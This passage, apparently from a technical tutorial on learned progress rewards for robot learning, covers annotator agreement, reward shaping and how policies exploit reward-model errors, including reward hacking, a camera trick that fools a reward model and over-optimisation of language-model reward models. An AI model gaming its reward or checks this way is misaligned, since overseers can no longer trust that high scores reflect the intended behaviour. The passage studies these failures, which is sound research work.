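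The green band in the sketching interface should make Priya's mistake rare, but it doesn't define "finished". If Mira counts the stack as complete when the green block touches the red one and Priya waits until the gripper has let go, their success labels will conflict between those two moments.

### Comparing different episodes

The ranking loss compares only frames from the same episode, but the policy learns from thousands of episodes together. If the reward model scored the same behaviour 0.2 higher per step in one group of recordings than in another, 100 steps of it would earn 20 more points of undiscounted reward in the first group.

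The success zone and the use of a single network to score all the frames keep the scores comparable across episodes and annotators. The success zone provides little guidance for the middle of a task. The shared network helps there because, when two episodes both show a gripper holding a green block, it processes the images similarly and so tends to give them similar scores, whoever sketched the episodes.

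That second safeguard is weaker when episodes look different from one another. Cabi and colleagues tested their robot on blocks and on toys such as a pony. If one annotator had sketched all the episodes with toys and another all those with blocks, the network could have learned a different scale for each, because the objects in the images would identify the annotator. Assigning episodes to annotators at random would prevent this without requiring more annotation.

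The problem affects progress marks less, because the Playhouse reward is a change in utility, which cancels any constant offset between episodes. But if the model spreads utilities further apart in some episodes than in others, the same progress still gets different rewards.

### Measuring agreement on order and values

*Kendall's tau* measures agreement on order. It takes every pair of frames and counts how many pairs two annotators put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

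$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Mira and Jonas agree on two of the three pairs, so their tau is $(2 - 1)/3$, or 0.33.

The *concordance correlation coefficient* measures agreement on the values themselves. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two annotators' average values, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances and $s_{xy}$ is the covariance, then

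$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar x - \bar y)^2}$$

It equals 1 only if the two curves are identical, and it falls when one curve is higher or steeper than the other. For Mira and Tom, it is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.0961}{0.0822 + 0.1206 + 0.0136} = 0.89$$

| Compared with Mira | Agreement on order | Agreement on values |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | 0.89 |
| Priya | 1 | 0.98 |
| Jonas | 0.33 | 0.64 |

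Jonas is the outlier on both measures. Priya is Mira's closest match on both, even though Priya's sketch is the only one that turns a success into a failure. A team that trains with a success threshold therefore has to check agreement about success separately.

The share of matching labels is a poor way to do that. Suppose the stack is complete in the last 20 of 200 frames. Mira puts those 20 in the success zone and Priya puts none there, so they agree on 90% of the frames. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if each person kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them at random:

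$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here, $p_e$ is also 90%, so kappa is 0. The same correction would lower the 87.56% reported for event categories by an amount that depends on how often each category occurred. Kappa would be 0.75 if chance alone produced 50% agreement, and 0.38 if it produced 80%.

Agreement statistics can also understate agreement. In *KathaTrace* (2026), which evaluates AI-generated picture stories, people's ratings on a five-point scale were so close together that chance-corrected agreement became unstable, so the paper relies on agreement about categories instead. Reward sketches have the same problem wherever little is happening. If one person draws three frames of the finished task at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 and another draws them at 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91, the curves are never more than 0.02 apart, yet their tau is −1. It makes more sense to calculate tau only from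 pairs of frames that at least one annotator drew more than 0.2 apart, since those are the pairs that can affect training.

### Evidence from tracing emotions

Researchers who study emotion collect curves that look much like reward sketches. A viewer watches a video and moves a marker up or down to show, for example, how exciting it is at each moment. *PAGAN* (2019), which describes an online tool for this, cites Yannakakis and Martinez, who compared two ways to record such reactions. They found that people agreed more when the labels were treated as categories than when the height of a continuous curve was treated as an exact value.

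*The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (2021) uses curves without an upper or lower limit, so viewers who have already reported great excitement can still report more. It recommends using the order of the values in these curves, because viewers judge each moment against what they have just seen and what they have become used to. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) similarly argues that people struggle to place their feelings consistently on a fixed scale. It cites work in market research, behavioural economics and emotion research in which relative labels made annotators more consistent.

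These findings support the decision to train on the order of sketched values, but they don't transfer completely to robot tasks. A finished task, such as a stacked block, gives every sketch a fixed point at the top of the scale, which feelings lack. People annotating robot episodes therefore probably have less trouble with scale than people tracing their excitement, at least near the end of an episode.

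Annotators who trace a video as it plays also react with a delay. *The Ordinal Annotation Game* (Pinitas, 2026) names this reaction lag as one of the problems that newer interfaces try to reduce. If one viewer reacts after one second and another after three, their curves can point in different directions for two seconds around every change, even if they agree about what happened. Reward sketching largely avoids this disagreement.

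The experiments Pinitas analyses suggest that agreement depends heavily on what people are asked to trace. Twenty people traced changes in the intensity of a colour and the pitch of a sound. Five researchers from the same group also watched one-minute clips from 30 shooting games and traced how engaging the play seemed. Everyone used the same software and a mouse wheel. Pinitas then reduced each curve to labels of rising, steady or falling, much like the direction labels for towel folding.

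For colour and pitch, annotators who changed their labels more often agreed more with the majority. An extra 0.1 label steps per time window went with about 6 percentage points more agreement. For engagement, the same increase went with about 10 percentage points less agreement. Pinitas concludes that active annotators pick up real changes when they are tracing something visible or audible, but follow personal criteria when it is abstract.

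The reversal may have a simpler explanation. If most people report no change most of the time, anyone who moves the wheel often will disagree with the majority for that reason alone. Pinitas argues that the colour and pitch tasks rule this out, because their data were processed in the same way. That argument holds only if the majority reported no change about equally often in both experiments, and a stimulus designed to keep changing may well produce a more active majority than a game clip does. Pinitas acknowledges that the material and the participants differed and that five annotators are very few, and describes the result as an association.

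Still, the distinction is useful for robot tasks. Judging whether a gripper has dropped a block is close to the colour task, while judging whether a half-folded shirt is neat enough to continue, or whether a remark in the Playhouse is relevant, is closer to judging engagement. Agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another, even with the same format and annotators.

### What to check before pooling annotations

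Measuring agreement requires several people to annotate some of the same episodes without seeing each other's work. A second person could sketch a tenth of the stacking episodes in about two hours. The sample should include failures and recoveries as well as clean demonstrations, because almost any two people will agree that the reward rises over a smooth, successful episode.

What to compare depends on how the annotations enter the training loss:

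- For sketches, the order of frames that are far enough apart to count, and the times at which each person's curve enters and leaves the success zone.
- For progress marks, the number of marks per episode as well as their signs, because an unmarked stretch also affects training.
- For stage labels, the distance in seconds between two people's boundaries, separately for each boundary. One vague boundary can hide behind several clear ones in an average.
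- For direction labels, kappa and a table of which labels people confuse. Mistaking a stall for slow progress matters less than mistaking an advance for a setback.
- For events, agreement on the category and then, where people chose the same category, agreement on the reference moment.

Some annotators should also label a few episodes twice, some time apart. If Mira's two sketches of the same episode differ by two seconds on when the stack was complete, a two-second difference between her and Priya needs no special explanation. If each of them repeats her own answer almost exactly but they still differ from each other, they are probably applying different rules, and collecting more annotations from both won't remove the difference.

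### When disagreement isn't noise

Some of the failure labels on human episodes in the Playhouse were plain mistakes, and others came from annotators who were too strict. A second opinion would catch most of the mistakes, but a strict annotator may be consistent and may even be right about what some users want. The Interactive Agents Team points out that an instruction to put a cup "near you" doesn't specify how close the cup must be.

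The trained reward model doesn't show such differences. Suppose 60% of annotators think that disturbing the towel's edge before the last fold makes the situation better, and 40% think it makes it worse. If their judgements enter the ranking loss of Cabi and colleagues as separate comparisons of nearly identical frames, the loss is lowest when the later frame scores 0.1 higher. The same margin also minimises the loss when everyone agrees, so the minority has no effect on the result.

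Under the Bradley–Terry formula used in the Playhouse, the best-fitting difference in utility is instead $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, for a 60/40 split and 2.20 for a 90% majority. The minority's judgments reduce the estimated difference, so a disputed step looks like a small one. The agent would get a larger reward for a trivial action that everyone approves of than for an important one that divides annotators.

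When annotators disagree about a rule, the team can often write it down. Mao and colleagues did this when they scored finished towels. A fold accurate to within 1 centimetre gets five points, one off by 1 to 2 centimetres gets four, and one off by 2 to 3 centimetres gets three. Two annotators with a ruler should rarely differ by much, whatever they think of the result. A written rule could also settle whether a stack counts before the gripper lets go.

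Rules don't help if people want different things from the robot, such as a quick fold or a tidy one. Pooling their annotations would produce a reward for whichever preference had more comparisons. Training a separate reward model for each preference, or including the preference in the instruction, would keep them apart. Pinitas recommends keeping the whole distribution of answers when no single majority answer is appropriate.

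Pinitas also suggests that someone who often departs from the majority may be paying closer attention. An experienced robot operator might mark a setback when the gripper grasps a block too close to its edge, while everyone else sees a successful grasp and marks progress. A majority vote would discard the operator's label as an error. A team can check such cases by watching what happens next in the recorded episodes, and if blocks held that way usually fall, the operator's labels are the ones to keep.

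## What a progress reward leaves out or gets wrong

A reward model could reproduce its annotations perfectly and still train a robot to behave badly. A policy might hold a block in the air until time runs out, because trying to stack it could lower the reward. It might also push other objects out of the basket, because nobody asked the annotators to look for that. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between what the annotations or the reward formula express and what people want. A more accurate network would reduce prediction errors, which policies can also exploit, but it wouldn't remove misspecification.

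### Level, change and shaping

The formula that turns progress into reward affects what a policy learns, even when the progress estimates are identical. Cabi and colleagues use the *level* of predicted progress as the reward at each step. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the *change* in utility, its equivalent of progress, from one step to the next. Nie and colleagues add a discounted change in progress to a success reward $r_t$, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The discounted change is a *shaping reward*, which guides learning, while the success reward defines the goal.

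If $p_t$ is the progress at step $t$ and the episode has $T$ steps, the three rewards are:

| Use of progress | Reward for step $t$ | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Level (reward sketching) | $p_t$ | $p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_{T-1}$ |
| Change (Playhouse) | $p_{t+1} - p_t$ | $p_T - p_0$ |
| Shaping (Event2Reward) | $r_t + \gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$ | 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus $p_0$ |

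The total in the last row is correct only if the final progress value, $p_T$, counts as zero, even if the robot has just finished the task.

### Why shaping can leave the best policy unchanged

Discounting multiplies the shaping reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Written out, the sum over the episode is

$$(\gamma p_1 - p_0) + (\gamma^2 p_2 - \gamma p_1) + \dots + (\gamma^T p_T - \gamma^{T-1} p_{T-1}) = \gamma^T p_T - p_0$$

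Every progress value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If $p_T$ is zero, only $-p_0$ remains. All policies that start from the same situation have the same $p_0$, so shaping lowers their returns equally and can't change which policy is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly explains that $p_T$ must be zero because each step subtracts the progress value that the previous step added, and no step follows the last one to subtract $p_T$.

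Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for any function of the state, which they call a *potential*. The potential doesn't have to measure progress accurately. Conversely, they proved that any other reward added to transitions may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that don't have this form. *ELLA* (2021) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal, collecting reward again and again. A robot that earned a bonus for every grip could similarly keep picking up a block and dropping it. With proper shaping, dropping the block cancels the reward for gripping it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out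 that individual steps in a cycle can still earn reward even though the total is fixed, so the grip can have a positive reward.

The guarantee protects the goal set by the original reward, so it requires an original reward. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) invokes the theorem for a reward whose formula contains only the discounted change in progress, with no success reward. If final progress counted as zero, every policy would have the same return, $-p_0$, and would be equally good. If final progress keeps its predicted value, the policy can learn to end in a high-progress state, but the theorem doesn't protect it from faults in the progress estimate.

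Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the best possible policy, not the one that a limited training run finds, so poor guidance can waste training without changing which policy is best. When Nie and colleagues used the same shaping formula with Robometer's progress estimates, training did worse than with the success reward alone on two groups of simulated tasks.

### Whether to risk stacking the block

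Suppose an episode has 200 steps and there is no discounting. Holding the green block keeps progress at 0.5. At step 100, the policy can keep holding the block or try to stack it. If the attempt succeeds, which happens with probability $q$, progress rises to 1.0 for the remaining steps. If the attempt fails, the block falls out of reach and progress drops to 0.2 for the remaining steps. The table gives the total reward from step 100 onwards.

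| Outcome | Summed levels | Total change | Success reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the block to the end | 50 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stacks it | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drops it | 20 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

With summed levels, the attempt is better on average only if

$$100q + 20(1-q) > 50$$

or $q > 0.375$. The total change gives the same threshold, because $0.5q - 0.3(1-q)$ is positive only if $q > 0.375$. A policy that could stack the block once in every three attempts would do better to keep holding it, and its success rate would be zero. With the success reward and proper shaping, holding and dropping both return −0.5, so the attempt is worthwhile at any $q$ above zero.

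Whether a robot should take a gamble with a 10% chance of success depends on how bad a failure would be. Nie and colleagues give failures no penalty, which makes sense for a block that can fall harmlessly into a basket. With a glass, people might want the robot to refuse the gamble. They could express this by combining the success reward with a penalty for breaking the glass.

The threshold of 0.375 depends only on how high the three situations score, so it doesn't express such a judgement about risk. The losses used for reward sketching also leave much of the scoring undetermined. In the earlier three-frame example, the loss was zero whether the approach, the grip and the finished stack scored 0.375, 0.475 and 0.90 or 0.05, 0.60 and 0.95. If a dropped block scores the same as the approach, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success $q$ is above 0.19 with the first set of scores,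 but above 0.61 with the second. Two reward models could therefore fit the same sketch equally well and still train one policy to make an attempt that succeeds 40% of the time and another to avoid it.

Robot episodes often end at a time limit, and progress has to be set to zero then too. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that otherwise the return includes final progress, which the policy can influence. If designers set final progress to zero only after a success, holding the block would return 0, stacking it 0.5 and dropping it −0.3, and the threshold would again be 0.375. Nie and colleagues set progress to zero at time limits in their simulated experiments, but for the real robots they mention only terminal states.

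### Telling failures apart

Proper shaping also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if success is the only reward and final progress counts as zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. An arm that nearly stacks the block then gets the same return as one that never touches it.

This matters more for algorithms that compare the total rewards of several attempts than for algorithms with a critic, such as the one Nie and colleagues used, which can learn from the rewards at individual steps. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long computer tasks, calculates that if 5% of attempts succeed, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 44% of the time. With only a success reward, every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, so the algorithm can't learn from comparing them.

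*Tev* therefore deliberately leaves final progress in the total, with a weight $\lambda$. A success earns $1 + \lambda$ and a failure at most $\lambda$, so every success still beats every failure. This preserves the ranking of finished episodes but not of choices with uncertain outcomes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, attempting the stack gives a higher expected reward only if $q$ is above about 0.11. This threshold is much closer to zero than 0.375, and a smaller $\lambda$ would bring it closer still. *Tev* considers its reward safe in groups without a success only because its progress measure is exact, since a program can compare the agent's work with a known correct result. A progress model for a robot can't guarantee that exactness.

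*DenseReward* (2026) also combines a success reward with a learned progress signal, scaled so that its total over an episode is comparable to the success reward. Scaling limits how much reward a policy can collect without finishing. Unless the progress terms cancel, though, scaling lowers the probability of success needed to make a risky attempt worthwhile but doesn't remove that threshold.

### How each reward treats speed

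Suppose two policies hold the block at 0.5 from the start and both stack it, one at step 60 and the other at step 150. Their summed levels are

$$60 \times 0.5 + 140 \times 1 = 170 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 150 \times 0.5 + 50 \times 1 = 125$$

The faster policy earns 45 more because it spends 90 steps at 1.0 that the slower policy spends at 0.5. The total change is 0.5 for both, so without discounting, it makes no difference how long the robot takes. The same is true of a success reward with proper shaping.

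Summing progress levels over an episode rewards speed only if the episode continues after the task is complete. If stacking ended the episode, a policy that held the block for the last 100 steps would earn 50, while one that stacked it immediately would earn only 1. Cabi and colleagues avoided this because their episodes ran for the full 200 steps unless a safety problem ended them earlier.

Discounting also makes faster successes worth more under the other two rewards. With $\gamma = 0.998$, which Nie and colleagues used for most of their simulated tasks, a success at step 60 is worth 0.89 and one at step 150 is worth 0.74. The shaping total is still $-p_0$, so this difference comes entirely from the discount on the success reward.

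A plain change in progress behaves differently, because its terms no longer cancel. In a very long episode, the discounted total is

$$-p_0 + (1-\gamma)\,(p_1 + \gamma p_2 + \gamma^2 p_3 + \dots)$$

This ranks policies in the same way as discounted levels do. Under the formula, a policy that can finish safely gains by finishing, because a finished task has a higher level than a nearly finished one. It gains by waiting in a high-progress state only when the last step is risky, as in the stacking example. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) calls the result a "Semantic Trap" and makes a broader claim than the formula supports, that a policy will move quickly to a high-progress state and stay there instead of finishing.

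### Cycles and careful movement

Some tasks are hard to describe as progress, whichever formula is used. Cabi and colleagues say that cyclical behaviour, such as walking, and tasks in which variable speed matters are hard to sketch.

A walking robot returns to nearly the same posture with every stride. If the annotator draws each repeated posture at the same height, the total change over a stride is zero, so a reward for change in height gives ten strides no more than standing still. If the reward is the height itself, the best policy would freeze in whichever posture scores highest. If the annotator draws a steadily rising line instead, almost identical frames get different values, which a network that sees single frames can't reproduce.

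For a walk to a particular place, the annotator can draw the distance covered. If the goal is just to keep walking, designers can reward each completed stride, or ask people to compare short clips, as Christiano and colleagues did for backflips. Rewards for strides don't cancel over a cycle, so they encourage the robot to repeat it, as the designer wants.

Even in tasks with a clear end, a progress reward can favor moving too fast. A robot that carries a full cup to a shelf passes through the same positions whether it moves gently or fast enough to spill. A single frame doesn't show the difference until the water is on the table, and until then summing the progress levels gives the faster policy more reward. The reward model could estimate speed from several successive images, but annotators would still have to draw a lower curve when the robot moves too fast. The arm's joint sensors measure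 speed directly, so a separate speed penalty is probably simpler.

### Necessary steps that look like setbacks

To put a red block at the bottom of a tower, a robot first has to take the tower apart. An annotator who judges each moment by how much of a tower is standing would mark this as a step backwards. The short-sightedness that the Interactive Agents Team warned about could arise this way. Annotators may focus on local judgements like this because they are easier to make, and the agent may then avoid an action that annotators often mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

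Suppose taking the tower apart lowers the utility by 0.3 and building the new one raises it by 0.8. Without discounting, the total change is 0.5, so the temporary loss does no harm. With the Playhouse discount of 0.96, the 0.8 gain is worth less than the 0.3 loss if it comes more than 24 steps later, so leaving the old tower alone earns more reward.

The opposite mistake is possible too. An action that raises the utility by 0.2 now and lowers it by 1.0 after 50 steps looks worthwhile, because the later loss counts for only 0.13.

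A discount closer to 1 would help in both cases, though it makes credit assignment harder. A higher discount would not help if annotators marked the dismantling but missed the later gain. In that case, the team suggests collecting judgements over longer interactions, but acknowledges that the agent would then get feedback less often.

Annotators with a recording can also look ahead and leave the dismantling unmarked if the robot later rebuilds the tower. But the reward model has to score the dismantling without information about what follows, so it may stop penalising policies that take towers apart and leave the blocks on the floor.

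A separate success reward with proper shaping handles the problem best. The loss of 0.3 still discourages the robot from dismantling the old tower during early practice, but it cancels over the whole episode. The robot earns the success reward only if it rebuilds the tower. Someone still has to judge whether the new tower is right, and the robot has to build it occasionally before it can learn from that judgement.

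### Side effects

In the block experiments of Cabi and colleagues, the baskets held a blue object as well as the green and red ones. Annotators sketched progress towards the stack, so an episode in which the arm pushed the blue object over the edge while stacking the other two could get the same reward sketch as one in which the blue object stayed in the basket.

Instructions to annotators can widen what the reward covers. The Playhouse guidance, for example, called for a negative mark when the solver knocked objects over. This works only for damage that the designers thought of and the annotator can see, so a scratch on the back of a shelf would go unmarked.

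Annotating a side effect also isn't enough if the reward formula cancels the annotation. Suppose annotators lower the progress curve by 0.1 from the moment the blue object falls out. If the reward is the total change in progress, the policy gets 0.1 less reward over the episode. With proper shaping, it loses nothing overall, because final progress counts as zero whether or not the object falls out. This cancellation protects the policy from bad progress estimates, but it also removes good judgements about side effects.

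With shaping, then, the designer has to account for side effects in the task reward, for example by counting a stack as successful only if the blue object is still in the basket. The success rule determines which behaviors bring the policy any lasting gain in reward. When Nie and colleagues had a robot insert a memory module, success required the module to be fully seated but didn't require the retaining clips to be engaged, so engaging them would not have increased a policy's reward in the long run.

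Some harms are too serious to trade against progress. If a faster route adds 0.2 to the reward and knocking over an object on the way subtracts 0.1, a policy will take that route and knock the object over. A limit outside the reward avoids this trade. The safety controller in the USB experiment capped the force on the key regardless of the predicted reward. In Nie and colleagues' insertion training, an operator could stop potentially unsafe movements, which ended the episode.

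### When the same image means different things

In one of Nie and colleagues' real-robot tasks, the arm has to press a blue, a pink and a yellow button in that order. If the buttons spring back, the table looks the same whether or not the order was correct. By the time the arm reaches the yellow button, the progress model's five most recent images may no longer show the blue one being pressed, so the model can't reliably detect a wrong order. Event2Reward still had the highest average success on this task. The person who judged success had watched the whole attempt and could withhold the reward if the order was wrong.

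The progress model can have memory too, as the Playhouse model does. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the shaping guarantee still holds if the potential depends on the full history of states. A model with memory could therefore assign progress values that depend on the order in which the buttons are pressed, without changing the best policy.

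Waiting needs memory for a similar reason. If a robot has to press two parts together for 30 seconds while glue sets, the task advances but nothing in the image changes. Nie and colleagues tell annotators not to automatically treat required waiting as a stall, yet five images taken a tenth of a second apart cover less than half a second of the wait. A longer memory would let the model recognise that the robot has waited long enough. It would also make it easier for the model to estimate progress from elapsed time in tasks where the two are unrelated, a shortcut that ReWiND tried to block. For the glue, a timer that starts when the parts touch would be more reliable than a model with either a short or a long memory.

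## When policies exploit errors in the learned reward

Early on, Cabi and colleagues often found policies earning high predicted rewards for behaviour that nobody wanted. They call these cases *delusions* and attribute them to annotated episodes covering too few situations. In the first round, annotators sketched rewards for randomly chosen demonstrations, most of which show a person completing the task. A half-trained policy gets into other situations, such as wedging the green block against the side of the red one. If no annotated episode shows this, the reward model's prediction for it doesn't affect the training loss and may happen to be high.

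Before the next training cycle, an annotator sketched rewards for some of the episodes in which a delusion had appeared. Two or three cycles per task were usually enough to make the reward predictions satisfactory. The paper doesn't describe any particular delusion, or report how many there were or how often policies exploited them. Some of the final policies' remaining failures could be due to delusions.

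The losses used for reward sketching could be one reason a single cycle might not be enough. Suppose the model predicts 0.93 for the wedged block and an annotator draws it at 0.3. Each of these frames adds $10 \times (0.93 - 0.70) = 2.3$ to the loss, so training lowers the prediction, but the success loss falls to zero once the prediction reaches 0.7. If the rest of the episode shows only the approach, and the annotator draws that at 0.2, the ranking loss adds nothing because 0.2 and 0.3 are too close together.

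A policy could therefore keep earning 0.7 per step for a wedged block, while holding the block properly might earn 0.5. Over the last 150 steps of an episode, a policy that wedges the block would earn 105. A policy that holds the block for 100 steps and then stacks it, at 0.9 per step, would earn 95. Sketching an episode in which the robot wedges the block and later grips it properly would help, because the ranking loss would then push the reward for the grip above the reward for the wedged block.

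### Why training finds the errors

Training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour has the highest predicted reward, and that prediction can be high either because the behaviour is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Even a few errors can therefore matter, because the policy is more likely to reach them than it would be by chance. The table gives an invented example in which the reward model uses a single camera.

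| Behaviour | Share of annotated frames | True reward per step | Predicted reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the green block stacked on the red one | 40% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Holds the green block in the air | 30% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Pushes the blocks apart | 25% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Leans the green block against the red one | 4% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Holds the green block close to the camera, so that it seems to be on the red one | 1% | 0.40 | 0.97 |

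The average error on the annotated frames is only about 0.03, but a policy that maximises the predicted reward will hold the block close to the camera all the time. The average error on its own episodes is 0.57, because this behaviour made up 1% of the annotated frames but makes up every frame of those episodes. The policy's *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with the best available behaviour, is 0.50 per step.

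Choosing the behaviour with the highest predicted reward tends to select an overestimate, even if the model has no systematic bias. For example, if the behaviours are equally good and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest prediction is on average 0.08 too high among 10 behaviours and 0.16 too high among 1,000. A more thorough search therefore widens the gap between predicted and true reward.

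Training also moves the policy away from the behaviour that people have judged. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that people have to keep annotating as training continues, because the reward model's scores are useful only near the current policy.

How easily a policy can reach unfamiliar states depends on the type of training. In offline RL, the reward model scores only stored frames, so it can mistakenly reward only states that were already recorded. The critic's overestimates of untried actions are a separate source of error. A policy that practises on the robot or in a simulator can also reach states that no recording contains, and the reward model will score those too.

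### Why some errors are unavoidable

A mathematical result suggests that almost any imperfect reward can be exploited to some degree. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it from work by Skalse and colleagues in 2022. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If $J$ is a policy's expected return under the true reward and $\hat J$ is its expected return under the learned one, this means that for some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

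$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, when the available policies include some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to its own. In that case, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

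The first three behaviours in the table show why it is so hard to avoid a reversal. The predictions put them in the right order and are never more than 0.03 off. Now compare a policy that always holds the block with one that stacks it in 53% of episodes and pushes the blocks apart in the rest:

| Policy | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always holds the block | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| Stacks in 53% of episodes, pushes the blocks apart in 47% | 0.524 | 0.504 |

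The learned reward ranks holding above the other policy, although the other policy is slightly better. A reward trained with a ranking loss can therefore order single moments correctly and still order policies wrongly.

The theorem has limited practical use, however, because it doesn't establish that training will find a reversal or that the reversal will do much damage. Choosing the wrong policy here loses only 0.024 per step, compared with 0.50 for the camera trick, but both count equally as hackable. For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues also proved that some imperfect but safe reward exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds as a correction. But this doesn't help someone tell whether their learned reward is safe.

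### Accurate reward models, failing policies

Controlled experiments show that the damage can be severe. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated episodes for each of three tasks. The labels came from a known reward function, so they contained no human mistakes. The episodes came from a skilled policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. New policies then trained on the learned reward or, for comparison, the true one.

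| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one trained with the true reward. On the reaching task, for example, the failing policy had an average predicted return of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. Poor training therefore can't explain these failures, since the learning algorithm did raise the predicted reward.

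In the feeding task, the reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance between them. In most training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a lower signed difference usually meant a better episode. The difference is negative when the spoon is behind the person's head, so the policy moved it there.

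On the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun quickly. The reward model correctly scored a still, folded arm below one that reached the target. But high joint speeds were slightly more common in good episodes in the training data, so the model had learned a small bonus for speed. The spinning arm moved so much faster than anything in the data that this bonus outweighed everything else. When Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs, performance improved greatly. This didn't help on the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the model needs.

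In a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model couldn't observe the food. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so a reward model can need information that the policy doesn't. This is particularly relevant to robots with a limited camera view.

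More accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. Adding noise to the preferences also made the policies much worse, while accuracy on the test comparisons stayed high. Anyone who tests a reward model only on held-out annotations could miss these problems, because held-out episodes come from the same sources as the training episodes.

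The failure rates themselves shouldn't be applied to reward sketching. Tien and colleagues' reward models learned from comparisons of whole episodes and received lists of positions and speeds instead of images. In the main experiments, they also stayed fixed while the policies trained, whereas Cabi and colleagues corrected their reward model between rounds by sketching rewards for episodes that showed new mistakes.

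### How far a policy can safely move

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how true reward changes as a language model is trained. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. Other reward models were trained on the gold model's preferences, and the gold model's scores served as the true reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward first rose and then fell, which is the typical pattern of *over-optimisation*.

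*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{K}$$

$K$ is the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the trained policy's choices differ from the initial policy's and is zero if they are identical. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training data. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain in true reward peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is about 4.5. It falls to 1.35 at $d = 8$, and beyond $d = 12.2$ the trained policy is worse than the initial one.

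The same work tested methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Correcting for answer length, an obvious feature to exploit, didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

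More annotation allows a policy to move further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain $\Delta$ in average true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward among answers. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

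Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted growth by training smaller models on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in the earlier work, the true reward came from a model, so the experiments don't show how well the formula fits human judgements.

The limit may also be too pessimistic for robots. The proof assumes that the true reward of one answer carries no information about another's, but two frames of a gripper holding a block usually deserve similar rewards. It also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards when choosing what to compare. This assumption fails when annotators repair delusions, because they pick episodes in which they can see that the predicted reward is wrong. A hundred sketches of such episodes could help far more than a hundred sketches of random episodes.

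### When wrong rewards do little harm

The good policies that Li and colleagues trained with zero, random or reversed rewards are compatible with the evidence of over-optimisation. They depended on a *pessimistic* algorithm, which assigns low values to actions leading outside the stored data, and on data biased so that staying close to recorded behaviour works well. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*.

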